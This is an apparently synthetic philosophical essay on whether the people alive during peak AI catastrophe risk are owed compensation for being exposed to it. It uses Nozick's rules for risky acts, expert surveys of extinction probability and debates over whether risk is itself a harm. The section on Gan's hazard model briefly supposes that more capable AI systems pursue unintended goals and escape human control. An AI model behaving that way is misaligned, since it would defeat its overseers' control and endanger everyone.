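# Compensation for exposure to risk and the people alive during peak AI catastrophe risk

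## The claim and the risk behind it

Compensation for exposure to risk is payment to people because somebody put them in danger, whether or not the danger ever hurts them. Compensation is normally paid only after one person has damaged another's body or property. Workers who breathed asbestos and people who lived near nuclear tests have sought compensation for exposure from governments and courts. Advanced AI raises the same issue for the world's whole population, because some of the people who build it think it could kill everyone.

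Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Alden, Minnesota, says his main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). No developer (a company, or a state acting like one, that builds the most advanced AI systems) needed his permission, and none asked for it. If the pessimists are right, he may die because of what developers build. He may also live to ninety unharmed, perhaps helped by the longer lifespans that panelists foresee in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Does anyone owe him something now, before the outcome is known?

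In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Altman had asked few or none of eight billion people before deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström does not conclude that Altman needed everyone's consent. If every person had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, but anything weaker leaves some people with a risk they had no chance to refuse. Häggström's remedy is collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters put AI risk at the center, but no country has held such an election. In a fall 2026 poll, 64% of Americans called AI's development too fast, but a poll gives nobody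 the power to refuse. Payment is one thing people might get when asking all of them is impractical.

### Four different bills

Suppose Theusch sent a developer a bill. He might be charging for any of four things.

A person could claim compensation for an injury, for example if an AI-run cyberattack shut down the hospital treating him and his condition worsened as a result. Losing his job to a self-driving truck would also be an actual harm, and it could happen without a catastrophe.

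Theusch could seek compensation for fear. That claim would depend on his state of mind, so a calm neighbor in the same danger could not make it. Theusch's own claim would be weak, because the trucks are what bother him.

A person exposed to the risk could claim the cost of precautions, such as stockpiling canned food. He would need receipts, and someone who spent nothing would have no claim on this basis.

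Theusch could also claim for the exposure itself, because somebody raised his chance of dying. This claim does not depend on his fear or his spending, and he could make it even if the danger never harmed him. A risk that somebody imposed and that never turned into injury is a *pure risk*, and whether pure risk alone can support a claim is the hard part of the subject. In the other three cases he can point to something he has suffered or paid for, but with exposure he can point only to a probability. The claims are easy to confuse. Evidence that people are anxious about AI supports a claim for fear but not one for exposure, and a court that rejects a claim for fear has not decided anything about exposure.

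When to pay compensation is a separate choice. Suppose a thousand people each bear a 1% risk of losing $100,000. With payment afterwards (*ex post*), whoever imposed the risk fully compensates the people who lose money, which comes to about $1 million for about ten people. With payment in advance (*ex ante*), the payer gives all thousand people $1,000 each before anyone knows who will lose, which also comes to $1 million. The two cost the payer about the same when the losses are financial. But if AI kills everyone, payment afterwards is useless because nobody is left to pay or collect.

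### What "peak" means

The people alive when AI risk peaks supposedly have the strongest version of this claim. The risk here is the probability, in any one year, that AI kills most or all people, given that it has not already done so. On this picture, the risk is low while AI is weak, rises as powerful systems arrive, and falls once people have learned to make those systems safe. It also falls if the catastrophe happens, because nobody is then left to be at risk.

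The economist Gan (2026) models this rising danger as a monthly hazard in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Hazards add up over time, so 0.01 a month for a year makes 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is $1-e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%. The hazard comes both from having a model of a given capability in the world, which is dangerous every month it is there (state hazard), and from training a stronger one with unknown properties, which is dangerous each time (step hazard). Both grow with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals nobody intended and better able to escape control. Safety research lowers the hazard, and what researchers learn today continues to protect against later models. Without that protection, the final model in Gan's scenario would carry a hazard about 57 times a ceiling of roughly 1% a month, so safety research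 would have to halve the hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling.

The scenario's numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month rush from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, an average hazard of almost 8% a month. "Catastrophe" here means irreversible loss of human control, which might or might not kill most people.

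Gan's model covers only the rise in risk, so the claim that risk will later fall needs a separate argument. State hazard continues during a pause. If developers stopped at a dangerous level of capability and safety research then stalled, the risk would level off instead of peaking, and people born decades later would be as exposed as Theusch.

Many people who work on AI accept the first part of the claim, that the risk of catastrophe is rising. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself this way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or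 control the systems. Two months later, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Others doubt the risk, some of them completely. Some of the interviewed researchers, mostly academics, had little concern about self-improving AI. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers an AI doomsday much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In October 2025, Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", after a team at University College London had approached more than 4,000 researchers. If the doubters are right, the claim to compensation for exposure may still be sound in principle, but the compensation owed will be tiny.

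The timing of the risk matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of specialists and practiced forecasters. In its April and May 2026 survey, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI able to outdo strong professionals at almost all desk work would exist before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Theusch would be about 82 in 2050, so on that forecast he might well die of something else before the worst years begin. But the panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

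### How large the risk is

The most useful recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the LEAP survey of May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel began with 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

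People at the laboratories tend to give higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticizes the post, arguing that no data support such numbers. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and around 20% from Elon Musk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20% in August 2026, but called all such figures wild guesses in the same interview. Each of these figures is one person's opinion, often with no date attached and no agreed meaning of "doom".

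*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. With no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Financial damage of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures don't measure the risk of death, and they don't show that the experts were more pessimistic than the LEAP forecast. The study also bears on the claim because the experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them.

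The older figure that people still quote comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions took the danger for granted. Who answers matters at least as much as what they are asked. Attendees of a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% to nearly the same question. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for the period to 2100, and a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that the group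 was heavily selected for shared beliefs.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection. Insurers can price a drug's side effects because they know what liver damage looks like. Nobody can list the things that might go wrong with advanced AI, so probabilities assigned to them lose much of their meaning. This seems right, and it makes an exact payment hard to calculate. It does less damage to the claim itself, since people can be exposed to a risk that nobody knows how to estimate. Häggström, whose own estimate of the risk is in double digits, thinks developers should have to show before each release that the risk is small.

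### One person's risk in one year

Comparing these totals with ordinary dangers requires yearly figures. If a total probability $P$ is spread evenly over $n$ years, the chance in each year is $1-(1-P)^{1/n}$. From mid-2026 to the end of 2030 is about four and a half years, so LEAP's 1% under rapid progress becomes a 0.22% chance of the event each year. A person's yearly chance of dying in it ranges from a tenth of that, if the death toll only just reaches the panel's threshold, to the full 0.22%, if everyone dies.

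For comparison, about 40,000 people a year die on American roads in a population of about 340 million, or 12 in 100,000.

| Estimate | Chance of the event per year | One person's yearly risk of death | Relative to US roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP to 2030, slow progress | 0.018% | 2 to 18 in 100,000 | about one-seventh to 1.5 times |
| LEAP to 2030, rapid progress | 0.22% | 22 to 220 in 100,000 | about 2 to 19 times |
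| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | over 1% | over 1,000 in 100,000 | about 90 times |

An American man of Theusch's age has roughly a 1% chance of dying from any cause in a given year, so Hubinger's figure would about double his risk. The slow-progress figure would barely change it. Over longer periods, even the panel's numbers get large. Its 5% by 2050 under rapid progress means each person faces a risk of between 0.5% and 5%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, puts the mortality risk from COVID-19 at around 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output to fight the disease.

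The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the peak. Under slow progress, the panel's medians imply a risk of about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from then to 2050, and 0.02% a year afterwards, so there is a small peak between 2030 and 2050. Under rapid progress, they imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. Neither set of figures shows anything like the AI Futures Project's 18 months of extreme danger, but averages over twenty years would hide such a spike. Forecasters who all expected a spike but disagreed about its date would also produce a smooth curve when their forecasts were combined.

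A total risk means little without the period it covers. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that recur every year, like an asteroid strike, from risks from a single event, like the arrival of a new technology. A 5% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.26% a year, or 1 in 390. A 5% risk in one year is 1 in 20, and 5% every year for 20 years adds up to 64%. People do mix up these periods. Shendruk, for example, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk. Häggström warns of a similar mistake with product releases. Someone who accepts a 2% chance of extinction from one new model will presumably accept it from the next, and after 35 such releases humanity is more likely than not to be extinct.

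Someone who lives through all 20 years bears the same 5% risk whether it is spread evenly or falls in a single year. For anyone who lives through only part of the period, the risk depends on the timing. If it is spread evenly, a person who dies of a heart attack after five years has borne a risk of about 1.3%, and a child born at the halfway point bears about 2.5%. If it all falls in the first year, the child bears none of it and the person who has the heart attack bears the full 5%, so a payment in advance would have to reach them before that year begins.

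## Nozick on risky acts: the driver with epilepsy and Russian roulette

Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, was a libertarian who thought a state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, because doing more would violate people's rights. Chapter 4 of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) discusses acts that might hurt somebody. One rule he considers there is to pay everyone exposed to the danger, whether or not they are hurt, which a developer might not expect from a libertarian.

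Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around the person. An act that enters the protected area, such as hitting someone or taking their car, is a *boundary crossing*. If the person consents, there is no problem. If not, a society can forbid the act and punish whoever does it, or allow it on condition that whoever does it compensates the person.

Nozick considers two sizes of payment. *Full compensation* is the least that leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened (p. 57). *Market compensation* is what the person would have got by bargaining beforehand (p. 65). Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 for the right to do something to you, and you would accept $200 or more. Full compensation is then $200, and market compensation is between $200 and $1,000, depending on who bargains better. In either case, Nozick tentatively assumes that you take reasonable steps to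 limit the damage, so you can't charge extra for losses you could easily have avoided (p. 58).

### Why paying is not always enough

Nozick rejects a rule that would let anyone cross any boundary as long as they pay full compensation, partly because it splits the gains unfairly. In the example, the deal creates $800 of benefit beyond your minimum price, and the company would keep all of it. Nozick has no theory of the just price, but he sees no reason why one side should always get all the gains (pp. 63–65).

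Nozick argues in a footnote that people can put a price on a place to dump side effects, as they can on other things (p. 64). He therefore rejects a reply that a developer might make, that the minimum compensation is enough for Theusch because the developer isn't buying anything from him and the danger to him is a side effect.

Nozick also argues from fear. In his example, a man slips outside a house, breaks his arm and collects $2,000, and his neighbor thinks he did rather well. But if a stranger told the neighbor, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promised $2,000 if he did it and nothing if he didn't, the neighbor would spend the month afraid (p. 66). An attacker can compensate his victim for the broken arm and perhaps for the fear. But if society allowed such attacks, many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them, because no single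 attacker caused their fear or clearly owes them money. Nozick concludes that society has a reason to ban such acts even when the attackers compensate their victims.

Nozick thinks almost no attacker could afford to get around this by paying everyone he frightens, and people would still worry about threats they hadn't heard (p. 68). The right payment would also be hard to set, because people see their fear differently once it is over.

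Nozick also points out a weakness in the argument from fear. Someone who knows he will get $500 more than full compensation would still dread the attack, even though he judges the attack and the payment together worth having (pp. 69–70). If people who grew up among random attacks would get used to them, fear is not a very deep reason for a ban. And a small enough chance of harm might frighten no one (p. 72). Theusch, who worries about self-driving trucks, is roughly in that position. The argument might support a ban on frightening AI projects, but it does little to support his own claim.

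Money also cannot fully compensate for some injuries. A rule that permits an act only if the victim is fully compensated therefore bans acts that cause these injuries (pp. 65–66). Death is the obvious case, since no payment leaves a dead person as well off as before.

### Why consent is not always necessary

Nozick doesn't forbid every crossing without consent either. If society punished accidents, people with the best intentions would live in fear of punishment. The victim may also be impossible to identify in advance, or known but hard to reach, like a man who has taken a six-month vow of silence in a monastery (p. 72). If asking costs more than the act is worth, requiring consent means losing the benefit. Nozick sees no sharp line between an impossible search and an extremely expensive one. A search for victims that used up the whole national product of the United States could be described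 either way.

Developers could use this argument, since they can't feasibly bargain separately with eight billion people. But Nozick's exception is for obstacles "other than the victim's refusing to agree" (p. 71). If developers avoid asking because many people would say no, the difficulty of asking everyone is a poor excuse. The poll in which 64% of Americans called AI's development too fast suggests that many would demand a high price, though it doesn't prove that they would refuse every offer.

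The benefits must also be large. Nozick does not think a marginal gain justifies crossing someone's boundary, even if the person is generously compensated, and he admits he has no way to decide how large the benefits must be (p. 73).

### Three rules for risky acts

Whether a risk should be allowed depends on more than its probability. Nozick compares trains with Russian roulette forced on passersby, using a gun with so many chambers that it is no more dangerous to them than the trains (p. 74). Society allows the trains and forbids the roulette because trains are useful.

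For any act that risks crossing a boundary, he lists three possible rules (pp. 75–76):

1. Forbid the act and punish whoever does it, even if they pay for any harm or cause none.
2. Allow the act if whoever does it pays the people it actually injures.
3. Allow the act if whoever does it pays everyone it puts at risk, injured or not.

I will call these three options the ban, pay-the-injured and pay-everyone. Nozick finds pay-everyone plausible if putting someone at risk is itself a boundary crossing, though whether it is one is disputed. He notes that employers already do something similar when they pay higher wages for dangerous jobs.

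People can convert one kind of payment into the other. In the earlier example, a thousand people each face a 1% risk of losing $100,000, and pay-everyone gives each of them $1,000. They can pool this $1 million and give $100,000 to each of the ten or so who lose, as pay-the-injured would have done.

People can also turn pay-the-injured into pay-everyone (p. 77). Under pay-the-injured, each person has a claim that will be worth $100,000 if the loss occurs, and can sell it today to a company that buys many such claims. The company will pay at most $1,000, and less if it faces little competition or has to wait long for its money. If it buys 1,000 claims at $950 each, it spends $950,000 and can expect to collect about $1 million. Everyone then has money in advance, as under pay-everyone.

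But the common fund works only if most people escape the loss. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that all thousand lose at once. If they do, the fund still holds $1 million but the losses come to $100 million, so everyone gets back 1% of what they lost. Selling claims can fail too, because no sensible company would pay Theusch anything today for a payment due after human extinction. Of the two rules, only pay-everyone would allow him to receive anything for that risk.

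Nozick comes close to this conclusion. He calls risks of death the hardest issue and writes that, if nobody can compensate for death, "the next best alternative" might be to pay everyone exposed, whether or not they are afraid (p. 77). He gives the idea one hedged sentence in a long chapter, then turns to selling claims as a way around the problem. Selling claims may be good enough for car crashes, where the payer and the buyer both survive.

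*Is the Risk–Liability Theory* gives an example with only one possible death. Medical scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits until Jones falls ill to compensate her, no award is likely to make up for her early death. Money paid now would at least reach her while she can enjoy it.

Compensating only the injured sometimes fails because nobody can identify them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the number of leukemia cases among a thousand exposed people from 10 to 15. The chemical caused five of the cases, but no test can show which five. The polluter could instead pay all 15 patients a third of their loss, or pay all thousand people for the risk.

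Nozick's main objection to pay-everyone is practical. Somebody would have to work out every risk that each person imposes on every other and then arrange the payments (pp. 76–77). If eight billion people all endangered one another, there would be about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of payer and recipient. With AI, ten developers and eight billion people make only 80 billion pairs, and a single fund could reduce that to one payment per person. Estimating the risk would still be difficult, but the bookkeeping would not be the main problem.

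In an aside on pollution, Nozick describes how such a system might work (pp. 79–81). If an airport makes nearby houses noisy, the airlines, and ultimately their passengers, should pay for soundproofing and then for whatever value the houses still lose. An AI developer could likewise spend money on safety first and then pay people for the remaining risk.

Nozick also considers a polluter who does twenty cents' worth of damage to every American. The total today would be $68 million, but nobody would go to court over twenty cents. He suggests letting any lawyer sue on behalf of the whole public and pay everyone who claims a share. Theusch would need a similar arrangement if his bill turns out to be small.

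### A developer who cannot cover the loss

Nozick finds it hard to say whether someone with neither money nor insurance may do anything risky (p. 78). If society forbids it, many people who would never have hurt anyone lose the freedom to take risks. If society allows it, other people bear any harm that results.

Advanced AI is an extreme version of this problem. If it killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, compensation of even $100,000 per death would come to $80 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly output. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay only an eightieth of that, so under pay-the-injured it would have a reason to count only an eightieth of the harm when deciding what to build. To enforce the rule for a catastrophe this large, regulators would have to require proof of funds before the work began. No developer could provide it, so the requirement would amount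 to a ban. Without the requirement, most of the compensation would go unpaid.

Under pay-everyone, developers would pay regularly for the possible loss. The LEAP figures for rapid progress put each person's yearly risk of death at 22 to 220 in 100,000. At the same $100,000 per death, developers would owe each person $22 to $220 a year, or $176 billion to $1.8 trillion worldwide. Most people would put a much higher price on their lives, so the real bill would be larger. But a developer that couldn't pay would find out before the catastrophe, and it couldn't avoid the bill by going bankrupt afterwards. For pollution, Nozick proposes the same test of whether the people who benefit from an activity would pay enough to cover its costs to everyone else.

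If the developer fails that test, the ban is the only option left. Would the rest of the world then owe the developer compensation for stopping it?

### Who collects under the "principle of compensation"

Under Nozick's *principle of compensation*, a person whom others stop from taking a risk is owed compensation. The principle does not require risk-takers to pay the people they endanger.

Nozick's main example is a driver with epilepsy (pp. 78–79). Other people forbid him to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel and kill someone, though he might have driven all his life without hurting anybody. In a society that depends on cars, the ban costs him a good deal, since he has to hire a chauffeur or take taxis. Nozick thinks the people who become safer should compensate him for this disadvantage.

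One objection is that if people have a right to stop a driver with epilepsy from driving, they owe him nothing, and if they have no such right, they should leave him alone. Nozick replies that they may have a right to stop him only if they pay him compensation (p. 83). This seems reasonable, since a city can have the right to take land for a road and still owe the owner for it.

The rule would be absurd if it covered everyone who wanted to do something dangerous. Nozick doesn't think you owe anything to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. He also doesn't think a factory's neighbors owe its owner for the profits he loses because they won't let him use a cheap but very risky process (p. 79).

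Nozick first suggests that the driver differs from the other two because almost everyone drives, whereas few people play roulette or run dangerous factories. But this depends on how one describes the act. Roulette is also a way of "having fun", and the factory owner is "earning a living" (p. 82). So Nozick turns to disadvantage, which he measures against a normal person's situation. The driver can't get around as other people do. The factory owner has lost his most profitable option, but he can still make money in the ways open to everyone else. Nozick allows that the owner might deserve some compensation if he could make a living only by using the dangerous process.

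Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, argues that this kind of disadvantage can't depend on a person's own tastes. Someone who loves hunting down the people who wronged him is worse off when a state takes over the job, but Nozick doesn't count him as disadvantaged. Handfield also separates the roulette player who sincerely wants to play from one who threatens to play only so that you will pay him not to. The sincere player loses something he values, though the loss doesn't count as a disadvantage, whereas the other was only selling relief from a threat he had invented.

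Under a ban, a large AI developer would most resemble the factory owner, since it could still sell weaker systems and its engineers could find other work. Nozick's test is whether the ban would leave the developer worse off than ordinary businesses. It would not, even if the developer argued that writing software is a normal activity. A small company that could build only the forbidden systems would have a slightly better case for compensation. A developer that announced a reckless project in the hope that governments would pay it to stop would have no case for compensation.

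Under the principle, a patient who hoped for a drug that a banned system might have discovered is also owed no compensation, because the patient has lost a possible benefit but nobody has forbidden the patient to do anything.

### Whether the danger is mutual

People put one another at risk all the time, usually without paying compensation. Nozick describes the legal scholar Charles Fried's explanation (p. 76), which is that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each needs to impose such risks to live as they want. For example, I am allowed to endanger you by driving to work, and in return you are allowed to endanger me by driving to yours. Nobody owes compensation because these permissions roughly offset each other.

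Nozick thinks separate payments would be fairer, though too expensive to arrange. Children are a particular problem for Fried's pool. A child killed by a driver has borne the pool's risks without ever having the chance to impose comparable ones (p. 77). This child will not become an adult, so the fact that every adult was once a child does not solve the problem.

Hansson, whose leukemia example appeared above, has proposed a different test. Everyone starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, and others can override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed, not just other people. Driving probably passes for most people, because they use the roads or eat food that comes by truck. AI could meet the requirement of personal advantage if its benefits reached each person it endangered, and a payment might help with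 that. But the system would also have to be equitable, which is hard to claim while a few companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear.

AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Sharing a danger suggests that the person creating it is sincere and gives him a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the risks mutual, as they are in Fried's pool. In Häggström's drawbridge example, the taxi driver would drown with his passengers, but they don't get to risk his life in return.

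A rough calculation shows that these risks are far from mutual. About one in every 8,500 Americans dies on the roads each year. If Theusch accounts for an average share of those deaths, the chance that he kills Sam Altman in a given year is about 1 in 3 trillion. If he is a hundred times as dangerous as average because he drives a truck, the chance is about 1 in 30 billion. The LEAP figures for rapid progress put Theusch's yearly risk from AI at 22 in 100,000 or more. If ten developers are equally responsible, each imposes a yearly risk of about 1 in 45,000 on him, more than 600,000 times the risk he imposes on Altman.

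Even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the trade would still be lopsided. A better reply for developers is that ordinary people help create the danger by paying for chatbots or owning shares in AI companies. That might reduce what developers owe those people, but it wouldn't change what they owe people who do neither.

A review on the legal site Jotwell of a book by the philosopher Oberdiek raises the same issue about roads. Most people both impose and suffer traffic risks, and the reviewer thinks it too restrictive to condemn such risks when they are mutual and the benefits are widely shared. But the reviewer grants that people who walk and never drive may have a stronger complaint. Nearly everyone is in a similar position with advanced AI, because they bear its risks without imposing them on others.

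### Objections to Nozick's approach

Nozick himself raises a serious problem for the idea that people have rights against risk. He finds no principled way to decide how large a risk must be before it violates those rights. He considers multiplying the probability of harm by its size and setting a limit on the result (pp. 74–75). But many believers in natural rights say that stealing a penny violates a right, so the limit can't be more than a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of wrecking a $100,000 truck has an expected cost of ten cents, so by that standard people would violate Theusch's rights just by driving past him.

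*Risk Ethics* reports that no one has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and that a limit that ignores an act's benefits would be implausible anyway. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder accepts that a right against all risk would require drastically restricting freedom, but thinks an ethics based on rights can't treat risks as harmless either.

A ban on risky acts needs a cutoff for how much risk is too much, but a payment can shrink with the risk. Someone who imposes ten cents of expected harm owes about ten cents, which in practice nobody bothers to collect. The lack of a clear cutoff is therefore a weak objection to paying people for exposure, provided that exposure deserves payment at all.

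Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who restrain a risk-taker must pay the risk-taker. This is different from a person crossing your boundary and paying you for it. The legal scholar Randy Barnett attacked the principle in 1977 as if it let people violate rights for a fee. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, corrects him, since the principle applies only when people restrain someone in order to reduce a risk. Quoting the principle in support of Theusch would hurt his case, because it is a rule for paying developers when they are restrained.

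The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes two ways to protect something that belongs to you. Under a property rule, others need your permission to take it. Under a liability rule, they can take it without permission if they compensate you for the loss. Elsewhere in the book Nozick defends rights protected by property rules, but the idea of paying to cross in chapter 4 seems to assume the weaker protection of a liability rule. The encyclopedia adds that when proper compensation is impossible, as with killing, the liability rule turns back into a property rule and consent becomes necessary.

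That seems to conflict with Nozick's remark that paying everyone exposed might be the next best rule for death. If nobody can compensate a death, he would seem to have reason to forbid every act that risks one. Presumably he doesn't because such a ban would end driving, surgery and most building work. Paying everyone exposed makes sense for risks of death that society has good reason to allow, but a developer can't settle whether society should allow a particular risk by offering money.

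Warren, a libertarian sympathetic to anarchism, thinks that crossing a boundary without consent is wrong with very few exceptions, such as an imminent catastrophe. Warren objects that Nozick lets people restrain others because of risk, including risks that nobody understands, and sees no principled limit to this. A government could restrain almost anyone by pointing to some possible danger. Warren would instead ask whether someone has begun an aggressive action. An armed robber breaking into a house has, but a group of known robbers meeting for pizza has not, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely.

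The distinction is clear enough for robbers but much less helpful for AI, where developers mean no harm and the danger comes from what they don't know about their systems. Warren concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". Training a new AI system looks a lot like one of those experiments, so the alternative is weakest in the case where Theusch needs it. The worry about unlimited government power is fair, but it applies mainly to bans, since a duty to pay for risk leaves the developer free to go ahead.

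Warren also doubts that anyone can name a fair price for a deal that the other person never agreed to. Nozick partly agrees, since he says that the best way to find market compensation is to hold the negotiation (p. 65). Some people would refuse any price. Warren objects that Nozick treats a fair offer as enough even when the person turns it down. If Theusch sent back the developer's check, he would be in just as much danger as before.

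These are good reasons to doubt that money gives a developer permission, but weaker reasons to think that the developer owes nothing. Barnett, who is as strict about rights as Warren, says that victims are still entitled to have what they lost restored as far as possible. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes a view common among rights theorists, that a person who infringes someone's claim and causes them a loss has a special duty, not shared by society in general, to make up at least part of it. On this view, a developer might have to stop and also pay for the danger it has already created. But the duty depends on there being a loss, and if AI never harms Theusch, it is not obvious what he has lost because of the developer.

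## A shot that misses: whether risk without injury calls for payment

In 1948 a California court ruled on a hunting accident. Two hunters, Tice and Simonson, had fired carelessly toward a third man, Summers, and one of them hit him. Summers couldn't prove whose shot it was, so the court let him collect from either or both. Suppose instead that everybody knows Tice hit Summers and Simonson missed. Suppose also that each shot had a 1% chance of hitting Summers, and that the injury costs him $1 million. Tice owes Summers for the injury, but does Simonson owe him anything?

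If AI never harms Theusch, developers will be in roughly Simonson's position. They will have put him in danger and got away with it.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks Tice alone should pay, according to *Causation and Liability*. She agrees that both men acted badly, but only Tice did the damage. Handfield and Pisciotta (2005), in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, find it arbitrary that two equally careless people owe such different amounts because one was lucky. They admit that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, since anyone who thinks debts depend on results won't agree that luck is irrelevant. A better argument would have to show that Simonson harmed Summers despite missing him, or that he owes Summers something without having harmed him.

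### Whether being at risk is a harm

Claire Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is itself a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want, so whoever imposes such a risk leaves them worse off, whether or not it leads to injury. Almost everyone would prefer not to have a bullet fly toward them, and Simonson frustrated that preference.

One problem with this is that people mostly dislike the risk of being shot because they dislike being shot. If Simonson's bullet misses, Summers has what he really wanted, which was not to be shot.

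A second problem is identifying when the risk does its harm. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Rowe imagines that Beth builds a machine that spins twenty lottery balls and shoots Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench, if number 13 comes out. The risk can't harm Adam when Beth builds the machine, because it isn't running yet, or when a ball comes out, because by then the gun has either fired or not. That leaves the time when the balls are spinning. But if somebody could predict perfectly that 13 won't come out, a guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk itself were a harm, stopping it should be worth something.

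A guardian without the prediction would pay a lot, and nobody has a perfect prediction about AI. Rowe answers that the risk then consists in what people don't know, and that somebody's ignorance can't by itself set back Adam's interests. This seems right about how Adam's life goes, but it doesn't show that Adam would be foolish to ask for money while the balls are still spinning.

Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the 1% refers to. If it is a fact about the world, it is presumably the share of similar shots that hit. Perhaps one in a hundred careless shots toward a man at that distance hits him, but none of the shots fired at exactly Simonson's angle in exactly that wind does. If the laws of physics settle every outcome beforehand, a precise enough description always gives 0% or 100%. Any figure in between depends on how finely people sort the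 cases, which depends on what they know. Whether Summers was harmed shouldn't depend on that, so Perry denies that losing a chance of staying unhurt is a harm in itself. Adler's *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) concludes that imposing a risk, in this sense of a frequency, should be neither a crime nor a tort (a civil wrong for which one can sue), at least if both require harm. For AI, such a frequency can't be calculated because there is no set of similar cases to count.

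John Oberdiek, whose book on risk came up above, argues that risk harms people by taking away options. People need enough acceptable options to plan their own lives. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of using the path safely, even if they all happen to go another way. Summers similarly loses the option of standing safely where he is while the bullets are in the air.

Rowe objects that the trap removes an option because it is really there, whereas Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Suppose Beth aims a six-chambered gun at Adam. She believes it holds one bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence the risk is one in six, yet Adam's bench is safe and he has lost no options. Another problem is that a baby asleep in a stroller next to Summers has no plans that a bullet could disrupt, but surely has as good a complaint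 as he does. AI would be an odd trap in any case, because Theusch can't avoid it by choosing a different path, and until something goes wrong he can do everything he could do before.

Fear and precautions are harms by anyone's standard, but Theusch owes for them separately, and they can't show that exposure to risk is itself a harm. If Summers had been wearing ear protection and never learned of the second shot, he would have suffered neither harm, and the risk would have been the same.

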